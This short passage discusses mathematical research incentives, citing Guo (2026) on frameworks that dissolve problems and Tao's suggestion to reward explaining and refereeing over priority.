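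Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, points to a deeper limit, which is that mathematics sometimes advances by building a framework in which the problem is no longer a problem. Whoever poses the problem can't ask for that framework, because nobody has thought of it yet. Tao would therefore change what mathematicians are rewarded for instead of how problems are stated, giving less credit for being first to a solution and more for explaining, refereeing and absorbing it.
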